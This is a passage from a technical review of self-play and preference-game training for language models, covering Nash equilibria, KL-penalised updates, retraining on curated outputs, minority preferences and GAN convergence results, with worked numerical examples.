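But multiplicative updates don't settle at this equilibrium. Suppose the groups are equal again and the model starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. C does well against a model that answers A most often, so its share rises. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and then A. With very small steps, the model follows a closed loop on which each response's share swings between 19% and 50%. With larger steps, KL(p*‖p_t) rises every round and the model spirals outwards. Near the equilibrium, with η = 1, one circuit takes about 65 rounds and leaves the model about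 35% further from the equilibrium. The model's average over a small circuit is still close to one third for each response, which is why theorems about the average iterate can hold.

Each model in the sequence also beats the one before it, as the DNO inequality requires, but on the closed loop the model returns to where it started. Repeated wins over the previous version are therefore weak evidence of progress unless the model also beats much older versions.

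Swamy and colleagues observed this circling in a simulation of a four-legged robot on a flat surface. They divided the surface into wedges and had the judge prefer positions in the wedge ahead of the robot's current one. At equilibrium, the robot's final positions are spread evenly around a circle. During training, the robot moved from wedge to wedge in full circles, so its positions were evenly spread only on average.

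Real preferences probably combine a ranking with some cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's preferences into a ranking, expressed as a difference of scores, and a purely cyclic part. Its training method weights the ranking more heavily at first and gradually brings in the cycles. If the ranking is strong enough, one response beats all the others and the cycle disappears.

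### Holding the model near a reference

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of weight τ to the game, so that each player pays for moving away from a reference model. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(w*(y)/τ)

where w*(y) is the win rate of y against p* itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always. In the 60/40 example, with a 50/50 reference, the log-odds of A at equilibrium are 0.1/τ. A penalty of τ = 0.1 therefore leaves A at 73% instead of 100%.

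Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, includes the reference in every update:

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y)^(1−ητ) p_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η w_t(y))

The table compares this update with the one without a penalty in the 60/40 example, with η = 1.

| Rounds | Share of A, no penalty | Share of A, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
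| 3 | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 73.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 73.1% |

After three rounds the two models are almost the same, although they would become very different with more rounds. A short run is therefore weak evidence of where its loop would settle.

The penalty also stops the circling. In the three-way cycle with an even reference, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, a small distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about a tenth each round. Munos and colleagues prove convergence of the last iterate for their own algorithm, Nash-MD, which differs from INPO in one respect. Its judge compares responses with those of a blend of the current model and the reference, rather than with those of the current model alone. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the distance after T rounds is at most

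KL(p*‖p_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for INPO with a constant at least four times as large. For τ = 0.1, even the Nash-MD bound is very loose. In the 60/40 example, the bound falls below a 50/50 model's starting distance only after about 7,200 rounds.

INPO's other contribution is to avoid estimating win rates. For each pair of responses from the current model, it uses a single verdict from the judge. It then trains the winner's log-probability to exceed the loser's by η/2, after adjusting for the reference and current models. One verdict is a poor estimate of a win rate, but the best fit across all pairs averages each response's verdicts over its opponents. Because those opponents come from the current model, the average reflects the win rate. This argument fails if the pairs come from elsewhere, a restriction that DNO's loss does not have.

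### The reference, the model's range and the judge

Suppose 90% of the demonstrations are A and 10% are B, but the judge prefers B to A in 60% of comparisons. SPIN, if it converges, reproduces the 90/10 split. Self-play with this judge and no penalty moves towards B until the model answers only B. If B is the better response, the model ends up better than the average demonstration.

Human demonstrations can still influence the result through the reference, which is usually a model trained on them. With a 90/10 reference and τ = 0.1, B settles at 23%. This is more than double its share in the reference, but most answers are still the less preferred ones.

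The model also has to be able to generate the better response. Multiplicative updates can't raise a response's probability from zero, and they are slow to make a rare response common. If B starts at one in a million and the judge always prefers it, B needs 28 rounds at η = 1 to reach half of all answers. With a penalty of τ = 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, B never exceeds 0.015%. These figures assume exact updates, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples and may never sample B. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harm from this limited exploration can grow exponentially with 1/τ for standard iterative methods, and proposes adding an explicit search for informative responses.

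Where the model can generate better responses, the judge limits how much self-play can improve it. A judge could give the right verdict on 98% of pairs drawn from the reference model and still always prefer one bad response. If that response makes up 1% of the reference model's output, about 2% of pairs contain it once, which could account for all the judge's mistakes. The equilibrium is then to give the bad response every time. Even with τ = 0.1, it makes up 60% of the answers, assuming the judge is indifferent among the rest.

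Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, prove a general version of this for methods that choose among a fixed base model's responses without retraining it. They show that the gap from the true equilibrium is at most a constant times εC, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model and C measures how poorly that model covers the possible responses. C is one divided by the model's probability of producing the rarest response. They also construct cases where no algorithm can get the gap below a smaller constant times εC. In the example above, ε is about 0.14 and C is at least 100, so the bound is too far above the largest possible gap to be informative.

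The risk increases as training moves the model away from responses the judge can assess reliably. *RSPO* (2025) makes this criticism of SPPO, which has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model and used a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters.

A judge can also be overconfident. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that SPPO's judge often gave one of two nearly identical responses a win probability close to 1. They attribute much of SPPO's instability to this overconfidence. Their method moves the target win rate towards 1/2 when the responses are similar in meaning. If only two responses are possible, this slows training without changing the unpenalised equilibrium, because the more popular response still has a target win rate above 1/2.

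### What happens to minorities

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. If one exists, the unpenalised equilibrium gives it all the probability, whether its majorities are 51% or 99%. Responses that only a minority prefers therefore get none, even with a perfect judge. Replacing scores with pairwise preferences does not by itself prevent the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe for reward maximisation.

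Swamy and colleagues present the minimax winner as a compromise that leaves no significant part of the population "consistently unhappy". That fairly describes an evenly balanced cycle, but in the 60/40 example, 40% of people always get the response they like less.

Voting theorists have nevertheless defended the same rule, which they call a maximal lottery. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed in 2025 that Nash training approximates it. No other distribution of responses would win a majority of comparisons against a maximal lottery. If two populations separately arrive at the same lottery, merging them doesn't change the outcome. Adding copies of a response doesn't change it either. If B comes in ten wordings that people like equally, A still beats each of them by 60 to 40 and wins.

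Xiao and colleagues prefer a model whose output reflects the division of opinion. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety and maximises

E[r(x, y) − log p_θ(y | x)]

The optimum is p(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 preference for A over B means that exp(r) is 1.5 times as large for A as for B, so the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. An ordinary KL penalty in the preference game can come close to this split. With two responses and an even reference, τ = 0.25 makes the model answer A 59.9% of the time, but it turns a 90/10 preference into an 83/17 split. An uneven reference distorts the split further because the penalty also pulls the model toward the reference's split.

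Preference matching does worse with copies. If B has ten equally good wordings, the formula gives A a weight of 1.5 and each wording of B a weight of 1. A's share falls to 1.5/11.5, or 13%, although 60% of people still prefer it to B. Almost any answer has many paraphrases, so this is a serious problem unless the method first groups responses by meaning. Preference matching also relies on scores, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

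Which rule is better depends partly on how people use the model. Suppose each user wants either A or B, in the same 60/40 proportions, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. Always answering A satisfies 60% of users. Matching satisfies only 52%, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but it gives the minority what they want 40% of the time instead of never. If users see two independent responses and can choose one, matching satisfies 76%, while always answering A still satisfies 60%. Unlike an election, a language model can give different people different results. If the prompt reveals what the user wants, a judge that takes this into account can favour A for some users and B for others.

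Without a Condorcet winner, and leaving ties aside, every equilibrium is a mixture, because every response loses to some other response. How often a Condorcet winner is missing depends on how preferences arise. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that cycles are highly likely under one standard random model of preferences. As a rough illustration, if a coin flip decided every majority, the chance of a Condorcet winner among n responses would be n/2^(n−1), which is 75% for three responses and about 2% for ten. Real majorities are less random than this because some responses are better than others. A cycle among poor responses also leaves the equilibrium unchanged if one good response beats them all.

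Even a mixed equilibrium need not represent people in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 55%, compared with 50% for C and 45% for B. Yet the equilibrium is 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets the largest share because A's margin over B is the largest. If that margin grew, C's share would rise further, even if nobody liked C any better.

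## Theory: retraining on selected outputs

In self-play with a judge, the model learns from both the winner and the loser of each comparison. A simpler method, the selection loop, discards the losers. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a person or a reward function picks one, and the next model trains on the picks by ordinary SFT. Such a loop can arise without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images per request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that the public dataset JourneyDB contains images picked this way, so any model that trains on it also learns from those users' choices.

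### From picks to preference training

In the model that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, each round draws K independent responses from the current model p_t. The picker chooses response y_k with probability

e^(r(y_k)) / Σ e^(r(y_j))

where r is the picker's reward and the sum runs over all K responses. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to K. If the next model fits the picks exactly, it is

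p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) H(y), with H(y) = E[K e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + Σ e^(r(y_j)))]

where the sum now covers the other K − 1 responses and E averages over them. The factor K appears because y could be any of the K responses on offer. The rest of the fraction is a probability, so one round can never multiply a response's share by more than K.

With K = 2, H(y) is twice the win rate of y against the current model. The loop is then a close relative of SPPO, which multiplies by exp(η w_t(y)) instead of 2w_t(y). With many options, the terms in the denominator add up to about K times their average, so K cancels:

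p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) e^(r(y)) / E[e^r]

Each round multiplies the probability of each output y by e^(r(y)) and rescales. After t rounds, the model's probability of y is proportional to p_0(y) e^(t r(y)). Preference training with a KL penalty of weight β leads to a distribution proportional to p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), so t rounds of selection and retraining are equivalent to preference training with p_0 as the reference model and β = 1/t. Ten rounds of plain SFT on selected outputs correspond to a KL weight of 0.1, even though SFT uses no explicit reward or KL penalty.

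Suppose pickers choose A over B in 60% of comparisons, so e^r is 1.5 times as large for A as for B. A model that starts out giving each answer half the time will give A 89% of the time after ten rounds of retraining if pickers choose between two outputs at a time, and 98% of the time if they choose among many.

### Where the loop ends

With many options, the average of e^r after a round is E[e^(2r)]/E[e^r]. This equals the old average plus Var(e^r)/E[e^r], so the gain is proportional to the variance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that for any K the gain is at least

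((K − 1)/K) Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward among the responses that the initial model can produce. The average keeps rising as long as the responses differ in reward. In the limit it reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes.

If the initial model gives the top-scoring responses some probability, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to those responses. Their probabilities grow by the same factor each round, so they keep their relative frequencies. For example, if the only two top-scoring responses start at 3% and 1%, they approach 75% and 25%, and the probability of every other response approaches zero.

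Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives continuous scores. If two responses differ by 0.01, retraining eventually eliminates the lower-scoring one, but even with many options, the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other take about 70 rounds to double. A short run therefore removes clearly worse responses but barely changes the odds between responses with nearly equal scores.

Selection can therefore raise the model's average reward above that of the demonstrations. If the initial model matches the demonstrations exactly and the demonstrations vary in reward, one round is enough. Further rounds approach the best response that the initial model can give, but they only multiply existing probabilities, so they cannot produce a response that started with zero probability.

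Language models give almost every string some probability, but here too a rare response takes many rounds to become common. If each round selects from four options, a response that starts with a probability of one in a million needs at least ten rounds to make up half the output, and it may disappear from the samples before then.

Selecting outputs by a reward can also remove kinds of output that the reward does not directly penalise. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then retrained it on selected samples of its own output. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whichever class that was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. A judge that favours confident or fluent writing could similarly suppress a minority behaviour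 that tends to appear in hesitant prose.

### Keeping real data in the mix

Developers can also keep some real data in every round. Let s be the share of picks in the training data. Then

p_{t+1}(y) = (1 − s) p_data(y) + s p_t(y) H(y)

Because of the first term, every response keeps at least 1 − s times its share of the real data, whatever the pickers choose. If half of the training data is real, a behaviour found in 10% of demonstrations cannot fall below 5%.

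If picks make up less than 1/K of the data, there is also a limit on how common any response can become. Because H is below K, a model that starts at p_data never makes a response more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as common as it is in the real data. With four options and 20% picks, the limit is four times. Ferbach and colleagues prove that KL(p_t‖p_data) is at most the logarithm of this limit. They also show that in every round the average of e^r stays above its average in the real data, by a margin proportional to its variance in the real data.

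Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, work out where such a loop comes to rest. With many options, the resting point is

p*(y) = (1 − s) p_data(y) / (1 − s e^(r(y))/c)

where c is the average of e^r under p* itself. The table applies this formula to the earlier example in which 90% of demonstrations are A and 10% are B, but pickers prefer B in 60% of comparisons.

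| Real data in each round | Share of B at rest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 100% |

The share of real data has much the same effect as the KL weight in preference training. When half the data is real, most of the possible gain disappears.

With many options, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for any positive share of real data, provided the real data includes the top-scoring responses. For a finite number of options K, their proof requires real data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, which is three quarters for four options. Whether the loop converges with less is an open question. They also show that without real data, the limit is sensitive to tiny changes in reward. Two tied responses keep their initial proportions forever, but the slightest change in one reward eventually shifts their entire share to one of them, though this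 may take thousands of rounds.

### When pickers disagree

A single reward cannot describe two groups that want different things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let each pick follow reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. With many options, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) [q e^(r₁(y))/E[e^(r₁)] + (1 − q) e^(r₂(y))/E[e^(r₂)]]

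Each reward has its own denominator, which protects the smaller group. If that group's favourites become rare, its average E[e^(r₂)] falls, so each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. Averaging the two rewards into one score before picking would remove this protection and generally leave a single winner.

Call the groups' favourites A and B. How well both survive depends on leakage, κ, which measures how strongly a group's reward supports the other group's favourite relative to its own. With κ = 0.05, a picker who sees one A and one B chooses the preferred one by 20 to 1. If A has share a, group 1's picks are A at least a/(a + κ(1 − a)) of the time. At rest, a must be at least q times this fraction. Solving for a, and repeating the argument for B, gives the bounds that Falahati and colleagues prove:

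(q − κ)/(1 − κ) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ)

With q = 0.7 and κ = 0.05, A settles between 68% and 74%. The proof's guarantee that both favourites survive holds only if each group makes more than a fraction κ of the picks, which here means more than 5%.

If A and B are the only responses, a group that makes a fraction m of the picks ends at the resting point with a share of exactly [m(1 + κ) − κ]/(1 − κ) for its favourite, or zero if this is negative. Leakage reduces the share by a far larger proportion for small groups than for large ones. With κ = 0.05, a 30% group's favourite ends with 27.9%, a 10% group's with 5.8%, a 5% group's with 0.3% and a 4% group's with nothing.

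Adding rewordings of a response does not change these totals. If B comes in ten equally good wordings, they split B's share, because each group's picks still make up the same fraction of the training data. Under preference matching, however, each extra wording increases B's total.

Falahati and colleagues describe the outcome as a fair compromise. They show that, among all mixtures of A and B, the q to 1 − q mixture is the weighted Nash bargaining solution. This solution, from the economics of negotiation, maximises

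(group 1's gain)^q × (group 2's gain)^(1−q)

where each gain is relative to the outcome in which the other group gets everything. Along this line of mixtures the gains are proportional to the shares of A and B, so the result follows for any two groups, however strongly each one feels. It also says nothing about a third response that both groups find acceptable.

A third response can in fact take over. For a finite set of responses, the large-K update is identical to a step of the EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting the weights of a mixture. It therefore never lowers

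q log E[e^(r₁)] + (1 − q) log E[e^(r₂)]

and, from a start that gives every response some probability, it converges to the maximum. Take two equal groups that give their own favourite a score of 3, the other group's favourite 0 and a compromise C 2.5. An even mixture of A and B reaches 2.36 on this measure, while C alone reaches 2.5. C therefore displaces both, although each group would choose its own favourite over C 62% of the time. The survival theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no response outside the two favoured regions gains ground. In a simulation by Falahati and colleagues with points on a plane, the two clusters merged into a compromise once the peaks of the rewards were about two units apart.

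The image experiments fit the theory less well. Falahati and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 generator for 25 rounds with two rewards, each favouring one class. They measured the spread over classes by entropy, which is zero when every image belongs to one class. Entropy ended at 1.10 when the picks were split evenly between the rewards, but at 0.04 when the split was 70/30. A model that produced the two classes in a 70/30 ratio would have scored 0.61, so the class favoured by the less-used reward had almost disappeared, although the idealised theory predicts that it survives. An even split also preserved more diversity in a text experiment with the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. After 30 rounds with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, about 60% of the word pairs in its output were distinct, against 47% to 49% with either reward alone.

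### How many options the pickers see

The survival theorem assumes many options, but interfaces usually show only a few. The following example is this reference's own calculation. Suppose 60% of pickers always take A if at least one of the K options is A, and 40% always take B if they can. If A's current share is a, its next share is

a′ = 0.6[1 − (1 − a)^K] + 0.4a^K

The first group chooses A unless all K options are B, and the second group chooses A only when all K options are A.

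| Options shown | A at rest | B at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 68% | 32% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Very many | 60% | 40% |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row. With two options, the retraining loop ends at the pairwise equilibrium, where the majority's favourite receives all the probability. With many options, it ends at proportional representation.

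The cause is the cap on H. When B is rare, the fraction of option sets that contain it is at most about K times B's share, and only 40% of pickers want it. B's share is therefore multiplied by about 0.4K each round. That factor is 0.8 with two options, so B dies out, and 1.2 with three, so B recovers. If nobody else ever picks its favourite, a group that makes up a fraction m of the pickers keeps that favourite only if mK is greater than 1. With four options, any group smaller than a quarter loses its favourite. A 10% group needs at least eleven options.

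A developer also cannot distinguish disagreement from indecision using pairwise comparisons that don't record who made them. Suppose there are no groups, and every picker leans towards A, choosing it in 60% of comparisons. With K = 2, this population produces exactly the same loop as the two committed groups. With many options, the committed groups end at 60/40, while the undecided population still ends with A alone.

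This distinction also matters for Zhao and colleagues' theorem about varied pickers. They add an independent random term to each option's score, so a picker who likes one A is no more likely to like the next, and the model has no groups with lasting tastes. Without real data, the loop still converges to the responses with the highest averaged reward and does not protect minorities.

With many options, the loop favours the response with the highest average of e^r rather than of r, which gives divisive responses an advantage. Suppose everyone gives one response a score of 1, while scores for another follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of e^r is 2.7 for the first response and 3.7 for the second, so the loop ends with the second even though its average score is lower.

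### Selecting one after the other

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two curators who select in sequence. The Owner, who represents the developer, picks from the current model's outputs, and the next model trains on those picks. The Public then picks from the new model's outputs, and these picks join the dataset for later rounds. A response must be picked by both curators to survive, whereas under random alternation it can survive if only one group favors it.

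Only responses that both curators rank highest survive. If there are none, the Public's choice among the Owner's favourites survives. The analysis attributes the Owner's advantage to selecting first, but order alone would not produce it. If each curator selected from what the other had kept, with many options, a full cycle would multiply each probability by e^(r_O + r_P), where r_O and r_P are the two rewards. The response with the highest total reward would then win regardless of who went first. The analysis instead assumes that each new model matches the Owner's selection exactly, while the Public's picks are only added to a growing dataset.

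The best-known result of *The Alignment Game* is an impossibility theorem. If the curators' favourites differ, the outcome cannot have all three of these properties:

- responses that only one curator favours survive, for both curators
- swapping the curators' rewards leaves the outcome the same
- the outcome does not depend on the initial model

The theorem is better read as a limit on filtering in sequence. The paper applies it to every recursive mechanism built on Bradley–Terry choices, which is too broad, because choosing the curator at random for each pick is one way around it. Suppose the Owner and the Public each have one favourite and are equally likely to make each pick, with many options to pick from and no responses other than the two favourites. The model then settles at 50/50 from any start that includes both favourites, so both survive, and swapping the curators changes nothing.

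### Changing preferences and models that share data

So far the pickers' preferences have stayed fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model produces. Each response has a list of features, and the reward measures how well these match the pickers' current preferences. After every round, those preferences move a little towards the model's average output. If the model trains only on picked responses, it can end up producing any single response every time. A response takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the pickers' preferences.

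At such a resting point, the users' preferences match the surviving response perfectly, so it gets the highest possible reward, whichever response it is. A rising approval score then no longer shows that the model has improved on its demonstrations. Showing that would require comparing the model's responses with the demonstrations by the users' original preferences, or by a standard that the loop cannot change.

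In an experiment on CIFAR-10, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share of the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With an initial preference for cats, the output shifted toward cats instead. But the preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original preference still had 82% of the weight at the end. Fixed preferences would probably have led to a similar collapse, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of preference drift.

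Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, the loop converges to the same point from any start. When selection favors preferred outputs as strongly as it did in the experiments, the proof requires that selected outputs make up no more than about one in ten billion training examples. In practice, a mix of 10% selected outputs and 90% real data was enough to keep the classes close to even from both starts.

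The choice of real data can also protect particular minority classes. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. When real images were selected evenly and made up half of the training data, all four classes fell below the target. When the selection was weighted by their method, all four stayed above it, although real images made up only a third of the data. The total cost was slightly higher because images of these classes were more expensive to collect.

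Models also train on one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models still converge if both use enough real data. But giving one model more human-selected data can lower its reward. In their example, a captioning model and an image model learn from each other. Extra curation improves the captions at first, but makes them worse once its effect on the image model feeds back to the captioning model.

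The loop in the published example never settles, because one pattern of change grows by a factor of 1.64 with each exchange between the models. A weaker coupling can produce the same reversal in a loop that does settle. Suppose curation makes captions one unit more accurate but less detailed. The loss of detail then lowers accuracy by 0.18 units in the first exchange, and each later exchange lowers it by 90% as much as the one before. These losses add up to 1.8 units, so accuracy ends 0.8 units below where it started.

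Zhang and colleagues also trained two image models, one whose picker preferred warm colours and one whose picker preferred cool colours. Raising the share of picks in the first model's data from 50% to 60% increased its reward as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model. When more than 30% did, the same change lowered the reward, because many of the additional picks came from the model with the opposite taste.

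## What GANs and adversarial imitation predict

SPIN's guarantee closely resembles the older one for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one player learns to tell real examples from generated ones while another learns to produce examples that pass as real. In theory, the generated distribution ends up equal to the data distribution. Chen and colleagues note the resemblance and say the main difference is that both players in SPIN are the same language model from different rounds. GANs were among the dominant methods for generating images in the late 2010s, so there is a long record of how well such a guarantee holds in practice.

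### The 2014 guarantee

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator network turns random noise into an example x, such as an image, and so defines a distribution p_g. A discriminator network D estimates the probability that x came from the data rather than from the generator. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

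V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_g[log(1 − D(x))]

where the averages run over real and generated examples. To find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, take one x at a time. It contributes p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data/D = p_g/(1 − D), so

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The optimal GAN discriminator, D*, assigns 0.75 to an image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output. The log-odds of D* are log[p_data/p_g], the same form as the best score in an exact round of SPIN.

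Substituting D* into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 JS(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is the average of the KL divergences from p_data and p_g to their midpoint. It is zero only when p_data and p_g are equal, so the generator's optimum is p_data, where the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this optimum if the discriminator reaches its own optimum after every change to the generator and each update acts directly on the probabilities p_g. In practice, the two networks take turns at gradient steps, which change their weights rather than changing p_g directly.

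### Circling the solution

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed what can go wrong with an example they called the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number, θ. The discriminator gives x the score ψx, where a higher score means that x looks more like a generated example. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. Near it, simultaneous gradient steps of size h are

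θ ← θ − (h/2)ψ

ψ ← ψ + (h/2)θ

Suppose θ starts above zero and ψ starts at zero. While θ is positive, ψ grows and pushes θ down. When θ reaches zero, the generator is exactly right, but ψ is at its largest and pushes θ below zero. ψ starts to shrink only once θ is negative. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles the solution forever. With simultaneous steps of any finite size, the pair spirals outwards. At h = 0.2, one circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the solution than it began.

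A penalty on the discriminator's slope stops the circling by shrinking ψ a little at every step. This works like friction, so the pair spirals inwards. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the same kind of penalty makes more general GANs converge if they start near the equilibrium.

The circling depends on a discriminator that keeps its slope from one step to the next. SPIN's discriminator resets each round because its score, λ log[p_θ/p_t], is zero for every response when the latest model becomes the new reference. Once the model matches the demonstrations, the full-distribution loss no longer changes it. SPIN can still oscillate when a small λ lets a single round move the model far past its target.

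The general algorithm that Li and colleagues analyse keeps each new reward close to the previous one. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and nothing penalises large rewards. If B is too rare, each round raises B's reward in proportion to the shortfall, then raises B's log-odds in proportion to the reward. Near the target, these steps are the same as the Dirac-GAN's alternating updates, so B's share oscillates around the correct value without converging. A guarantee for the average iterate permits this kind of behaviour. Their practical loss is less prone to this oscillation because it restarts the score from zero each round and penalises large scores.

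### Games with no equilibrium

Training in the Dirac-GAN circles an equilibrium, but Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that some GANs have none. If the generator can reproduce the data, an equilibrium always exists, with a discriminator that gives everything the same score. If the generator cannot, an equilibrium may not exist.

Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator can choose any mean but no standard deviation above 1. Its closest match has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best discriminator against this generator has the log-odds

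log[p_data/p_g] = (3/8)x² − log 2

so numbers further from zero look more real. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by moving its mean away from zero in either direction. But then it no longer matches the data as well as it could, and the discriminator can exploit the shift. No pair of strategies leaves both players with nothing to gain.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the networks had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective against the frozen discriminator. In all six runs the objective improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality, so the good images had depended on the discriminator continuing to adapt.

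SPIN does settle in the normal-distribution example. Its discriminator can only produce scores of the form λ log[p_θ/p_t], where the model can produce both distributions. Let p_t have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing the mean of p_θ raises scores on one side of zero and lowers them on the other, which doesn't help because the data are symmetric. Reducing the standard deviation lowers scores for numbers far from zero, even though these are more common in the data. No choice brings the loss below its starting value of log 2, so SPIN stays at the closest match. Using one network for both players restores the resting point, but only because the discriminator cannot represent the remaining difference.

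### What a limited discriminator misses

Goodfellow and colleagues' derivation lets D be any function, whereas a real discriminator has a limited number of parameters, p. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that such a discriminator can fail to detect that a generator has few distinct outputs. Suppose the generator only repeats m random examples from the data. If m is at least p/ε², up to constant and logarithmic factors, then with high probability no discriminator of that size can distinguish the generator's output from the data by a margin of more than ε.

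The proof works by counting discriminators. For any one of them, the average score over m random examples is within ε of the true average, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in mε². A network with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but a finite set, whose size is roughly exponential in p, approximates them all. When mε² is sufficiently larger than p, the chance that any function in the set is off by more than ε is small. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this takes about 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't remove the limit, which comes from its size. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, still includes the result and says that a small measured distance can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak.

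The theorem shows that a repetitive generator could pass, but leaves open whether training produces one. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested this using the birthday paradox, which says that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. More generally, duplicates become likely after about √N draws from N equally common possibilities. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of generated images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked these by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of size s contained a duplicate at least half the time, they estimated that the model produced no more than about s² distinct images.

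| Model | Images | Batch size for likely duplicates | Implied number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 |

DCGAN's output was less varied than its training set of about 200,000 face photographs. Stacked GAN's output for cars was also less varied than the 6,000 car images in its dataset. The duplicates among the generated images looked quite different from the nearest training images, which rules out simple memorisation. In a rough test with DCGANs, diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, much as the theory suggests.

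The estimate assumes that the outputs are about equally common. If a single image made up 10% of the output, duplicates would be likely within 20 draws, no matter how varied the rest was. The test is sensitive to Σq², the probability that two random draws match. One minus this probability is the diversity measure introduced earlier for correct responses, so the same test could work on a language model.

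For SPIN, parameter count is unlikely to be the limiting factor. Chen and colleagues used a model with about 7 billion parameters, for which p/ε² is about 700 billion at ε = 0.1. A discriminator this large may instead memorise the 50,000 demonstrations, the problem discussed earlier. Arora and colleagues show that, for continuous data, a discriminator with unlimited capacity can perfectly separate a finite sample from the distribution that produced it. The generator could then become indistinguishable from the sample only by repeating it.

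Short training runs make full memorisation less likely, but they also limit what the discriminator learns. If the model doesn't learn to recognise some rare behaviour in two passes over the data, its score can't reflect a shortage of that behaviour on new prompts. So SPIN's discriminator can be too weak even with billions of parameters.

### Why GANs drop modes

Even with a perfect discriminator, the original GAN objective does little to prevent mode dropping. In the earlier example, 90% of the data are type A and 10% are type B, and the model produces only A. The divergence that SFT minimises is then infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.036 out of a maximum of 0.69.

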